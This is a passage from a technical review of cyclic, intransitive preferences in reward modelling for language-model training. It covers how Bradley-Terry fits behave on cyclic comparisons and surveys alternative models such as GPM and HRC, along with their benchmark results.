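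This is good evidence against simple sampling noise, but it does not quite rule out every model with one score per item. A difference in Borda scores only approximates a difference in underlying scores, and the approximation is best when those scores are close together. Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail when some items have noisier scores than others, even if a single ranking still exists. The conflicts also appeared in tasks with correct answers, so they do not necessarily reflect competing values. In the several rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices between cities, Denver came third of 50 in two and 41st in the dominant one.

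Other studies report how often cycles occur but don't estimate how many would arise from noise alone. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) had three models compare long answers to open questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of triples, Llama-4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. These percentages exclude triples in which answer B beat both A and C, because such triples can't form a cycle. Excluding them raises the rate, so a judge choosing at random would score 33% rather than 25%. If the labels A, B and C were arbitrary, the three results correspond to roughly 3%, 8% and 11% of all triples.

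Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied decisions about who should get help first. Three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, compared households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and patients arriving at a Boston emergency department. The study uses a method that Kendall and Babington Smith published in 1940. With one vote on every pair of n items, the number of cyclic triples is

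T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over all items i of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2,

where sᵢ is the number of comparisons that item i wins. The first term counts all triples. The second counts the transitive ones, each of which has exactly one item that beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is one minus T divided by its largest possible value. For 30 items that largest value is only 27.6% of all triples, and the percentage approaches 25% as n grows. In one round of votes on a large set, even the most cyclic judge possible therefore looks much like a random one.

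The models in the triage study were far from that extreme. Their coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means about 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic. Pokharel and colleagues argue that the noise was unlike that of a Bradley-Terry model because this rate stayed the same as the number of cases grew. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, the rate should fall roughly as 1/n². But they formed the smaller sets by sampling cases at random from the full set, so a random triple from a smaller set is also a random triple from the full set. The expected rate would therefore stay constant for any judge, including a perfect Bradley-Terry one, and noise could still account for the 2% to 5%.

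The study shows that stable rankings don't prove that a judge's preferences are transitive. A judge can produce the same cycles each time. Qwen2.5-7B had the most cyclic triples in three of the four data sets, yet in all four it gave the most similar rankings when the researchers repeated the procedure on a new sample of pairs.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges violate transitivity more often when the options are close in quality. Noise would produce the same pattern, because it reverses small margins most easily. The paper also found that non-transitivity can make a ranking of language models depend on which model serves as the baseline. In the usual example, A beats B 70% of the time and C beats B only 40% of the time, so a test with B as the baseline ranks A above C, even though C beats A 80% of the time in a direct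 comparison.

More capable models seem to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle for choices involving Quora questions, across 20 models. Part of the trend comes from weaker models that favour one position, and without the models most prone to this, the correlation was −0.60. On a second set, based on work tasks, it shrank to −0.25, which chance could easily produce.

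Zhang and colleagues found fewer cycles, but still some, when a model judged one criterion at a time. They generated several answers to each of 100 prompts and had Qwen3-14B compare them using a checklist, giving either one verdict on the whole checklist or a separate verdict on each item. They queried the model five times per comparison and averaged over both answer orders, which removes much of the random error and position bias. Cycles became common under both methods once there were enough answers. That increase is hard to interpret without a noise baseline, because ten answers form 120 triples and a prompt counts as cyclic if even one triple is. Cycles may also occur only among the weaker answers, in which case one answer can still beat all the others.

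### The lack of evidence about people

Results for model judges are weak evidence about people, whose errors and biases differ, and direct evidence on the human comparisons used to train language models is scarce. Tversky's experiments concerned gambles and applicants. InstructGPT's contractors gave rankings, which cannot contain cycles. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences, but nearly all come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 counts a comment as preferred if it appeared later than another and has a higher score. Because these labels follow the order of numerical scores, they cannot form a cycle.

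Developers may also remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, calls human preferences "often intransitive", citing earlier work. Its pipeline corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they create cycles that contradict a reward model checked against human-verified data. Researchers who need cyclic data sometimes build it themselves. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes answers already rated on several criteria and selects three such that each beats another on a different criterion. Comparing each pair on its own criterion then gives a cycle. Data built this way can be used to test whether a model can learn cycles, but not to estimate how common they are.

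*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected human votes on every pair, though for images. Two panels of five professional designers compared graphics from four image generators, using nine criteria and 80 prompts for each. No designer's verdicts contained a cycle, but the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed any conflicts. A panel's majority verdicts were cyclic on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected if designers ranked at random.

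Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking with individual noise, and that the panels contain no factions. The comparison with random rankings only partly supports the first conclusion. It shows that designers agree more than they would by chance, but not that noise around one ranking would produce as many cycles as they found. The second conclusion goes too far, because a panel can contain factions without producing cycles. If three designers hold one ranking and two hold its exact reverse, the majority preference always matches the ranking of the three, so it has no cycles.

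The closest evidence from chatbots comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons, dropped ties, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Even the best set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, measured as a weighted sum of squares. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, the unexplained share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of runs. In the usual three-answer example, the same measure with equal weights gives 83%.

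The misfit in the Arena votes is therefore probably real, but small. It doesn't necessarily come from a cycle, since a clear ranking whose odds don't follow Bradley-Terry would produce a similar misfit. Pooling could also produce it, because the items are language models rather than answers to one prompt, and the votes come from many prompts and people. If coding questions make up more of the votes for one pair of models than for another, the pooled odds can deviate from Bradley-Terry even when a Bradley-Terry model fits the votes on each kind of question perfectly.

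## What a single score per answer recovers from cyclic data

A Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, but a developer who fits the model to cyclic comparisons still gets a score for every answer, without any warning from the fitting process. The scores have a definite meaning, which depends on both the judges' preferences and which pairs the developer chose to compare.

### Matching each answer's wins

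Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Let w(y, z) be the share of all comparisons that are between y and z. The loss is lowest when, for every answer y,

sum over z of w(y, z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = sum over z of w(y, z) · P(y beats z).

The left side is how often the model predicts that y will win, and the right side is how often y does win. If y wins more than the model predicts, raising its score reduces the loss, so the fit settles only when the two totals agree for every answer. Individual pairs can still be wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. The equation is old: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it back to Ernst Zermelo, though he and the early authors who rediscovered it assumed that the model was true. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence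 of Intransitivity*, show that it has exactly one solution even for cyclic preferences, provided the comparisons connect all the players. (Adding a constant to every score makes no difference.)

In the running example, suppose judges compare each pair equally often. In one round of three comparisons, A wins 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 on average, B wins 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and C wins 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Each answer is in two comparisons, so halving these totals gives Borda scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.60. Because A and B have the same total, they get the same fitted score, say 0. The model then predicts half a win for A against B, which leaves 0.4 of A's 0.9 wins to come against C. C's score must therefore be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

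All three totals are now correct even though all three probabilities are wrong, because the model underestimates each answer against one rival and overestimates it by the same amount against the other. It even predicts that C beats B 60% of the time, when C actually loses 60% of the time.

When judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted order is the Borda order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for any preference matrix. The result holds because an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, and the fit makes predicted and actual win rates equal.

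The Borda order can differ from the majority's even when there is no cycle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. X's Borda score is 0.51 and Y's is about 0.70, so Y ranks first even though X beats every rival. Liu and colleagues prove in general that reward-based training can miss an answer that beats all the others. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues show that this ranks answers instead by the number of majority contests they win. In the running example, each answer wins one contest, so all three scores would be equal.

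### Who chose the pairs

Now suppose judges compare B with C eight times as often as they compare either of the other pairs. Their preferences stay the same, but the fit changes:

| | True value | Equal comparisons | B against C eight times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| C beats A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Scores of A, B, C | – | 0, 0, 0.405 | 0, 0.33, 0.07 |

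B now ranks first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it. B against C has eight times the weight, so the fit gets that pair nearly right and does worse on the other two.

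Later training magnifies the difference. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third and the KL penalty has β = 0.1. The best policy then multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It answers C about 97% of the time with equal comparisons, and B about 90% of the time with the uneven ones, although A beats B in 70% of comparisons.

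Uneven comparisons can also make the order of the scores differ from the order of plain win rates. In the second data set, A wins 45% of its comparisons and C wins 44%, yet C has the higher score because most of its comparisons were against B. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns alongside its proof that the Borda result may fail in this way. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the result that covers many uneven designs. If both answers in a pair come independently from the same policy, the fitted order is the order of win rates against that policy. A policy that gives A with probability 1/17, and B and C with probability 8/17 each, produces the eightfold imbalance in the second data set. Against this policy, A wins 45% of the time, B 54% and C 47%, the same order as the scores.

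Munos and colleagues prove this in general. If the best Bradley-Terry fit to data from one policy gets the win probability wrong for any pair, then fitting to data from some other policy with the same possible answers gives different score differences. The proof shifts the policy's probability towards one answer in the misjudged pair. The old scores matched the other answer's win rate against the old policy but don't match it against the new one, so the fit has to change. The scores are independent of the sampling policy only when a Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Iterative training therefore changes what the scores mean, because it draws new pairs from the latest policy.

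Hamilton and colleagues prove a similar result for Elo ratings by leaving pairs out. If no one compares C with A, the scores can exactly match A's odds over B and B's odds over C, and A ranks first. Leaving out A against B puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first. In each case the model fits the data exactly, so a developer who checks the fit will find nothing wrong.

The pairs can also become uneven by accident. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-duplicates shift the scores. Suppose the model writes one A, one C and three versions of B that judges like equally. If the developer samples these five texts equally often, A's win rate against the field is 56%, C's is 50% and each B's is 48%. A now has the top score because it has more chances to beat B. One remedy is to give less weight to answers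 that have many close neighbours, but this requires choosing a measure of closeness.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, but it has the same problem because its solution also favours answers according to their win rate against the sampling distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some preferences with a clear ranking, a suitable sampling distribution can put the best answer in any position except last. Under strong stochastic transitivity, however, a higher-ranked answer does at least as well against every rival, so no sampling distribution reverses the order. The same holds for Bradley-Terry scores when both answers in a pair come from one policy, but it can fail when the pairs are chosen in another way, as *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows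 with an example.

### Judges whose differences the model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which criterion the judge was told to use. Their Borda theorem covers all such cases, since fitting depends only on the pooled probabilities. They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions and can tell them about a grant for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather read something else, but a minority badly needs the information. Mentioning the grant may have a large average benefit, but each comparison counts as one win or loss regardless of the stakes, so the fitted scores favour leaving it out.

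Scores rank answers by average benefit if judges' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, independently across answers. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it are much more spread out than opinions about most answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, Bradley-Terry or otherwise, can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit that training delivers. For reward-based training with a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply judges distinguish between answers, or even be unbounded, depending on how the pairs are sampled.

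Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect of pooling two criteria by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a data set in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. The result fits the theory but doesn't test the Borda rule, which assumes that each answer can have any score. A neural network's scores are linked through shared parameters, and this can cause errors that never occur with Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are a linear function of fixed features, the fitted scores can rank one answer above another even when every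 judge prefers the second.

### Why developers still use scores

For n answers, a preference matrix has n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities, while a scoring model has n scores. In Chatbot Arena data with 129 language models, that means 129 scores instead of 8,256 probabilities. Pairs share scores, so each comparison improves the predictions for many pairs, including pairs that no one has compared. A scalar reward also takes less computation to use, because the developer can score each answer once rather than compare it with every rival.

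Tang and colleagues tested whether these advantages outweigh a wrong formula. They rejected the Bradley-Terry model in all eight of their data sets, which covered chess, Go, tennis and other games as well as Chatbot Arena. They then used several rating systems to predict each result from earlier ones. In seven of the eight data sets, Elo or one of two other systems with a single rating per player had the lowest prediction loss. These beat both a version of Elo that can represent cycles and a table of past win rates for each pair. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A flexible model has less error in the long run but more while it is learning, and in most games the players had met too few opponents for the flexibility to help.

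Two of the eight data sets are much denser than the rest, and so closer to what a developer with plenty of comparisons would have. Chatbot Arena had about 23,000 comparisons per model, and the losses were almost identical: 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6611 for the version that allows cycles and 0.6619 for the table. Any cycles among those language models must therefore be weak or rare, at least after pooling over prompts. The other data set covers 27 types of deck in the card game Hearthstone, with about 4,600 games for each. Allowing cycles helped there, lowering the loss from 0.6898 for Elo to 0.6847. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.6931, so the version that allows cycles improved on guessing by about two and a half times as much as Elo did.

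The extra loss from ignoring a cycle depends strongly on how far its win rates are from 50%. If each of three answers beats the next with probability 1/2 + δ, the best scores are all equal, and the extra loss per comparison is about 2δ². This is 0.08 for win rates of 70% and 0.0008 for win rates of 52%. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove a similar general lower bound, which grows with how common cycles are and with the square of their strength in log odds. In the running example, the extra loss is 0.085 when each pair is compared equally often. If one prompt in twenty had such a cycle and a Bradley-Terry model fitted all the others exactly, the average extra loss would be about 0.004.

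Dong and colleagues also argue that a reward model with richer features can do worse, because it distinguishes more answers and so reveals more cycles. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a scoring function doesn't have to use every feature, so adding detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The increase they measured must come from how they fitted the scores or reduced the features, and it doesn't justify using less detailed features to hide cycles.

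More data doesn't remove the error caused by a real cycle or any other departure from the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues trained scoring models on simulated comparisons, increasing the number from 128 to about 131,000. When the true preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they didn't, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the scores approached the best possible ones in both cases.

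### When a practitioner should stop here

A single score per answer is enough if repeated votes show no more cycles than noise would produce, or if a model that sees both answers predicts new comparisons no better than the scores do. Sparse data can also justify using scores, because a weak cycle isn't worth modelling if the developer can't measure it reliably. But low average loss alone doesn't justify using scores, because a policy trained on them can still learn to give the wrong answer on the few prompts with strong cycles.

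A developer can check for this by refitting the scores with different weights on the pairs. If the top answer stays the same under any plausible weighting, the choice of pairs hardly matters. In the running example the top answer changes from C to B, so the judges' preferences alone don't determine the winner. Like any test for cycles, this check needs votes on every pair in a loop.

Scores can work even for strongly cyclic preferences if the developer only wants to beat a known, fixed policy. If that policy also supplied both answers in every training pair, the top-scoring answer is the one with the highest win rate against it. If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, that answer is C. But if rivals can respond to C by always answering B, they will win 60% of the time, and the developer needs a model that can predict that B beats C.

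## Models that can represent cycles

In the running example, C has the best overall record but loses to B. No model that subtracts one score from another can represent that loss together with the other two preferences. Several other kinds of model can, and they differ in how much computation they need and which cycles they can represent.

### Reading both answers together

The most direct approach is to train a classifier that reads the prompt and both answers and outputs the probability that the first is better. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. One joins the three texts with separators and adds an output layer to a language model. The other, which Munos and colleagues used, prompts the language model to say which of two summaries is better and trains the model's score for one reply token. Neither design forces the answers into a ranking,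 so the classifier can output 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three pairs in the example. It can also compare the texts in detail, which helps when two answers differ only in a date or one step of a proof.

This flexibility takes a lot of compute, because the number of calls grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair takes 10 calls for five answers and 2,016 for 64, and each call processes two answers.

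The predicted preference can also depend on which answer comes first. Most language models process text from left to right, so they process the second answer in light of the first but not the other way round. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but leaves the outputs highly asymmetric. Suppose a classifier gives A a probability of 0.75 against B when A comes first, and gives B 0.35 when B comes first. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.10. Averaging 0.75 with 1 − 0.35 gives A 0.70 in either order, but requires twice as many calls.

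A classifier can also be wrong about one pair without being wrong about any other, so its errors can be easy to miss. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out that data do not directly constrain a preference model outside the region they cover, and that a policy trained against the model can learn to favour answers the model overrates. They look for such errors by training a language model to write rival answers on which several preference models disagree. People can then label those pairs.

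### One vector per answer

A vector model reads each answer separately, as a scoring model does, but gives it several numbers instead of one. In the simplest case there are two, so each answer is a point (a, b) in a plane. The model sets the log odds that answer 1 beats answer 2, log( P / (1 − P) ), to

s(1, 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Applying σ turns the log odds back into a probability. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of s, so the probabilities for the two orders add up to one.

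In the running example, the log odds are 0.847 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C and 1.386 for C over A. These points reproduce all three:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.847), C = (−0.479, −1.386).

For B against C, for example, the formula gives 0 × (−1.386) − 0.847 × (−0.479) ≈ 0.406, a probability of 0.6.

Each answer beats any answer less than 180° anticlockwise from it around the origin. A is at 0°, B at 90° and C at 251°. The anticlockwise angle is 90° from A to B, 161° from B to C and 109° from C back to A. All three angles are less than 180°, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

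The idea is older than its use with language models. In the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016, each player has a blade, a, and a chest, b, and the model predicts the winner by comparing each player's blade with the other's chest. In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues studied the case where two numbers describe each player, which they called the disc game.

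Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Back to Blackwell*) use a language model to produce the numbers. Their General Preference embedding Model, or GPM, gives each answer a vector v(y) of 2k numbers, which amounts to a point in each of k planes, and adds up the scores from all the planes:

s(y, y′) = ⟨R v(y), v(y′)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. R is a matrix with k copies of this block along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

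| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Each block rotates one plane by a quarter turn and is skew-symmetric, like the table of margins. The language model has to run only once per answer, and comparing the vectors afterwards takes very little computation.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every answer has the same second number c. The formula then becomes c(a₁ − a₂), a difference between two scores. The points all lie on a line that does not pass through the origin, and their order along the line is the ranking.

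Zhang and colleagues also prove that vectors of this kind can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of log odds, including cyclic ones, and note that Balduzzi and colleagues had proved similar results. The proof gives each answer its own plane. In A's plane, A sits at (1, 0), and every other answer sits at (0, h), where h is half of A's log odds over that answer. A's plane and B's plane each supply half of the log odds between A and B. In every other answer's plane, A and B lie on the same line through the origin, so their score against each other is zero. This construction uses n planes for n answers, but a standard decomposition of skew-symmetric matrices needs at most one plane for every two answers.

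The theorem assumes a finite table and vectors that can be chosen freely. It doesn't guarantee that a network with three or four planes can produce suitable vectors for the thousands of answers it may be given, or that it can learn to do so from a limited number of comparisons.

The trained model is also more restricted than the theorem assumes. To keep training stable, Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length one. A separate part of the network, which receives only the prompt, sets each plane's weight. With a single plane, all answers lie on a circle, and the log odds between two answers are a constant times the sine of the angle between them. This version can't reproduce the running example, because by the law of sines the three log odds in such a cycle must form the sides of a triangle, and 0.847 and 0.405 add up to less than 1.386. A second plane removes the restriction, because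 answers can then differ in how much of their length lies in the first plane.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a related model. The learner knows each answer's features in advance and estimates only the skew-symmetric matrix that connects them, which makes it possible to prove regret bounds.

### An answer that beats the whole cycle

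Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats each of A, B and C 90% of the time. Vectors in a single plane cannot represent this, whatever their lengths. Every answer that D beats must lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from D, so all of them lie in one half of the plane. Any two answers in that half are less than half a turn apart, so the one reached first going anticlockwise from D beats the other. The answers that D beats therefore have a ranking and cannot form a cycle.

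Adding a second plane solves the problem. In the first plane, A, B and C keep their positions and D is at the origin, where its score against every answer is zero. In the second, A, B and C are all at (0, 1) and D is at (2.197, 0). This gives D log odds of 2.197 over each of the others, a 90% probability of being preferred, and leaves the comparisons among A, B and C unchanged.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues more broadly that, for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that GPM cannot represent together with an answer D that beats all its members. The proof spaces the members evenly around a circle and gives each the same position in every plane. D's log odds against them then follow a sine wave around the circle, so with enough members some of them must beat D. But this only shows that those vectors are a poor choice, because the same preferences among the members fit into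 one plane, which leaves the other planes free to represent D's wins.

The claim does hold for some other cycles. Suppose a cycle's exact log odds use every plane in the model, and each member's log odds against the others add up to zero. D's log odds against the members must then be a weighted sum of the members' rows, so they also add up to zero and can't all be positive. With two planes, the smallest such cycle has five answers. Adding another plane lets the model represent D beating every member.

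### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes a model that handles the ranking separately, based on a decomposition by Balduzzi and colleagues. Each answer's ranking score is its average log odds against all the answers, counting zero against itself:

- A: (0 + 0.847 − 1.386) / 3 = −0.18
- B: (−0.847 + 0 + 0.405) / 3 = −0.15
- C: (1.386 − 0.405 + 0) / 3 = 0.33

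Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log odds leaves the cyclic part:

| | Log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The cyclic part is 0.88 for each pair, taken in order around the loop. The three values add up to log 14, the same total as the log odds, and no choice of scores can change this total.

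The ranking part depends on which answers are in the set. With three copies of B, the scores become 0.23 for A, −0.09 for B and 0.03 for C, and A moves from last place to first. The scores also differ from those of the Bradley-Terry fit, which gives A and B equal scores because it matches wins rather than log odds.

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, or HRC, adds a Bradley-Terry score r to the vectors:

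s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + ⟨R v(y), v(y′)⟩.

One network produces the score and the vector, along with a weight for the cyclic term that depends only on the prompt. A single plane is now enough for the running example, even with vectors of length one. Three vectors 120° apart supply the circulation and r supplies the rest. An answer like D is no problem either, since a high score can outweigh the cyclic term. (The paper clips r to a fixed range, so D's lead can't be arbitrarily large.)

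If vectors can have any length, GPM with one more plane can represent everything HRC can, because a score is a plane with one coordinate held constant. Any advantage of HRC must therefore come from training, since the network doesn't have to learn that most preferences follow a ranking.

Training does not cleanly separate the ranking part of the model from the cyclic part. The vectors carry no ranking information only if they average to zero. In a model trained from Gemma-2B, a small open language model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is a large offset for vectors of length one. The size of the trained model's cyclic term therefore does not reliably measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

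### Tests on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They made the cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. Each set had 216 to 363 instances. They trained a GPM and a Bradley-Terry model from Gemma-2B for 50 passes through the data, then tested both on other comparisons from the same sets. The GPM's accuracy was 100% on all four sets, while the Bradley-Terry model's was 50% on one and 62% to 63% on the others.

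A scoring model such as Bradley-Terry can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so its accuracy on these cycles can't exceed 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results came close to that limit, though Zhang and colleagues liken the results to random guessing. The experiment confirms that GPM can represent cycles when the data contain them, but it doesn't test whether the model would find any in people's judgments.

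The paper also argues that cycles occur without a change of criterion, using three answers (A, B and C) about an arts centre in Mississippi as an example. It explains why some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C, and others C to A, but it reports no votes on these pairs. The ratings on the four criteria add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, so they produce a ranking rather than a cycle.

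*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tested the harder case, in which a fourth answer beats all three members of a cycle. The models first learned to recognise the best answer, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, the accuracy expected from getting that answer's three comparisons right and guessing the other three. They then learned the cycle, and accuracy rose towards 100%, except for GPM with one plane, which failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the half-plane argument. HRC learned faster than GPM with two planes and reached a higher final accuracy.

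### Tests on ordinary comparisons

RewardBench is a standard test of whether a preference model can pick the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Both papers report results on it for models trained on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for models built on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Gemma, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | Llama, Zhang and colleagues | Llama, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* |
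|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.9 | 79.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| GPM, one plane | 80.3 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| GPM, two planes | 80.4 | 80.8 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
| GPM, three planes | 82.3 | – | 91.9 | – |
| HRC, one plane | – | 82.2 | – | 91.8 |
| HRC, two planes | – | 81.8 | – | 92.0 |

On Gemma, one-plane GPM led Bradley-Terry by 5.5 points in the original paper but only 1.2 in the later one, mostly because Bradley-Terry scored almost five points higher in the later paper, while GPM changed by less than one. Bradley-Terry may have improved because the later paper multiplied the scores by ten inside the loss for every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues list this setting only for GPM.

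The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain any of these gains. Each test question has one preferred and one rejected answer, so a single score per answer could get every question right. At most, cycles in the training data might have distorted the Bradley-Terry scores. The gains also tend to be smaller on Llama, the larger network, than on Gemma. If cycles were the cause, a larger network should not help Bradley-Terry narrow the gap, because no network can fit a cycle with one score per answer. If the extra outputs mainly make learning easier for a weak network, the gains should shrink on a larger one, although scores above 90% also leave less room for improvement.

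Training details matter about as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions of GPM on Llama, with one to four planes, with or without the length restriction, and with or without the prompt-dependent weights. The versions' average scores ranged from 90.2% to 91.9%, and three scored below Bradley-Terry.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also reports results on RewardBench 2, where the model must usually pick the best of four answers. On Gemma, HRC averaged 57.6% at best, GPM 56.4% and Bradley-Terry 55.9%. On Llama, HRC reached 71.0% and the other two 70.1%. The paper emphasises HRC's lead on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.51% on Llama against 73.53% for both alternatives. But every score in this category is a multiple of 1/102, so the lead is one question.

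A better experiment would give a scoring model the same extra outputs as GPM but have it combine them into a single score. If it did as well as GPM, GPM's gain would come from its extra capacity. Testing both models on prompts where repeated votes have established a cycle would measure what the ability to represent cycles adds.

### Tests in language model training

A preference model is also useful if it helps to train a better language model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures this by using a language model to judge the trained model's answers against those of GPT-4-turbo. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

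Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with two self-play methods, using preference models of two sizes. In all four combinations of method and model size, GPM gave a higher plain win rate than Bradley-Terry after the last round, but a lower length-controlled one. In one case, the GPM-trained model's answers were 65% longer. They suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers, but GPM may instead have learned a stronger bias towards length. When they corrected for length during training, the length-controlled win rates after one round were almost identical, at 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry.

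Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got a much larger gain by using GPM differently. Their method samples eight answers to a prompt and compares each with the other seven, separately in each of GPM's three planes. It rescales the results so that every plane has the same spread, then adds them up using weights that depend on the prompt. If one plane starts to dominate, a controller reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty. These results all start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, use eight-billion-parameter preference models and have GPT-4-turbo as the judge:

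| Training method | Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, Zhang and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| Self-play, Zhang and colleagues | GPM | 41.5% | 39.0% |
| Standard online reinforcement learning | Bradley-Terry | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| Method of Umer and colleagues | GPM | 48.3% | 56.5% |

Umer and colleagues attribute the gain to treating quality as several dimensions, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit just one. Cycles probably contribute little, because the method averages each answer's results over the group. In a group with one A, one B and one C, the circulation of 0.88 helps each answer against one rival and hurts it equally against the other, so the effects cancel. Circulation matters only when the group is unbalanced. If the policy mostly answers C, for example, B meets many Cs and scores well. The comparison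 with Bradley-Terry changes the preference model, the rescaling and the controller together, so the 14.6-point difference is not the effect of GPM alone. With the self-play method in the table, GPM had a lower length-controlled win rate than Bradley-Terry, so the results depend heavily on how training uses the vectors.

For HRC, the benefit again depended on the size of the preference model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained a language model for three rounds with ordinary self-play, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the length-controlled win rate was 43.0% for HRC and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With those built on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 40.6% for both. The paper's own self-play algorithm, which emphasises the ranking part early in training, raised HRC's win rate to 44.8% with Gemma-2B and 41.9% with Llama-3.1-8B.

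### Mixtures of consistent judges

A model can also produce cycles by combining several rankings, in the same way as Condorcet's voters. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models gives each type of judge k a weight wₖ and a separate set of scores rₖ:

P(y beats y′) = sum over k of wₖ · σ( rₖ(y) − rₖ(y′) ).

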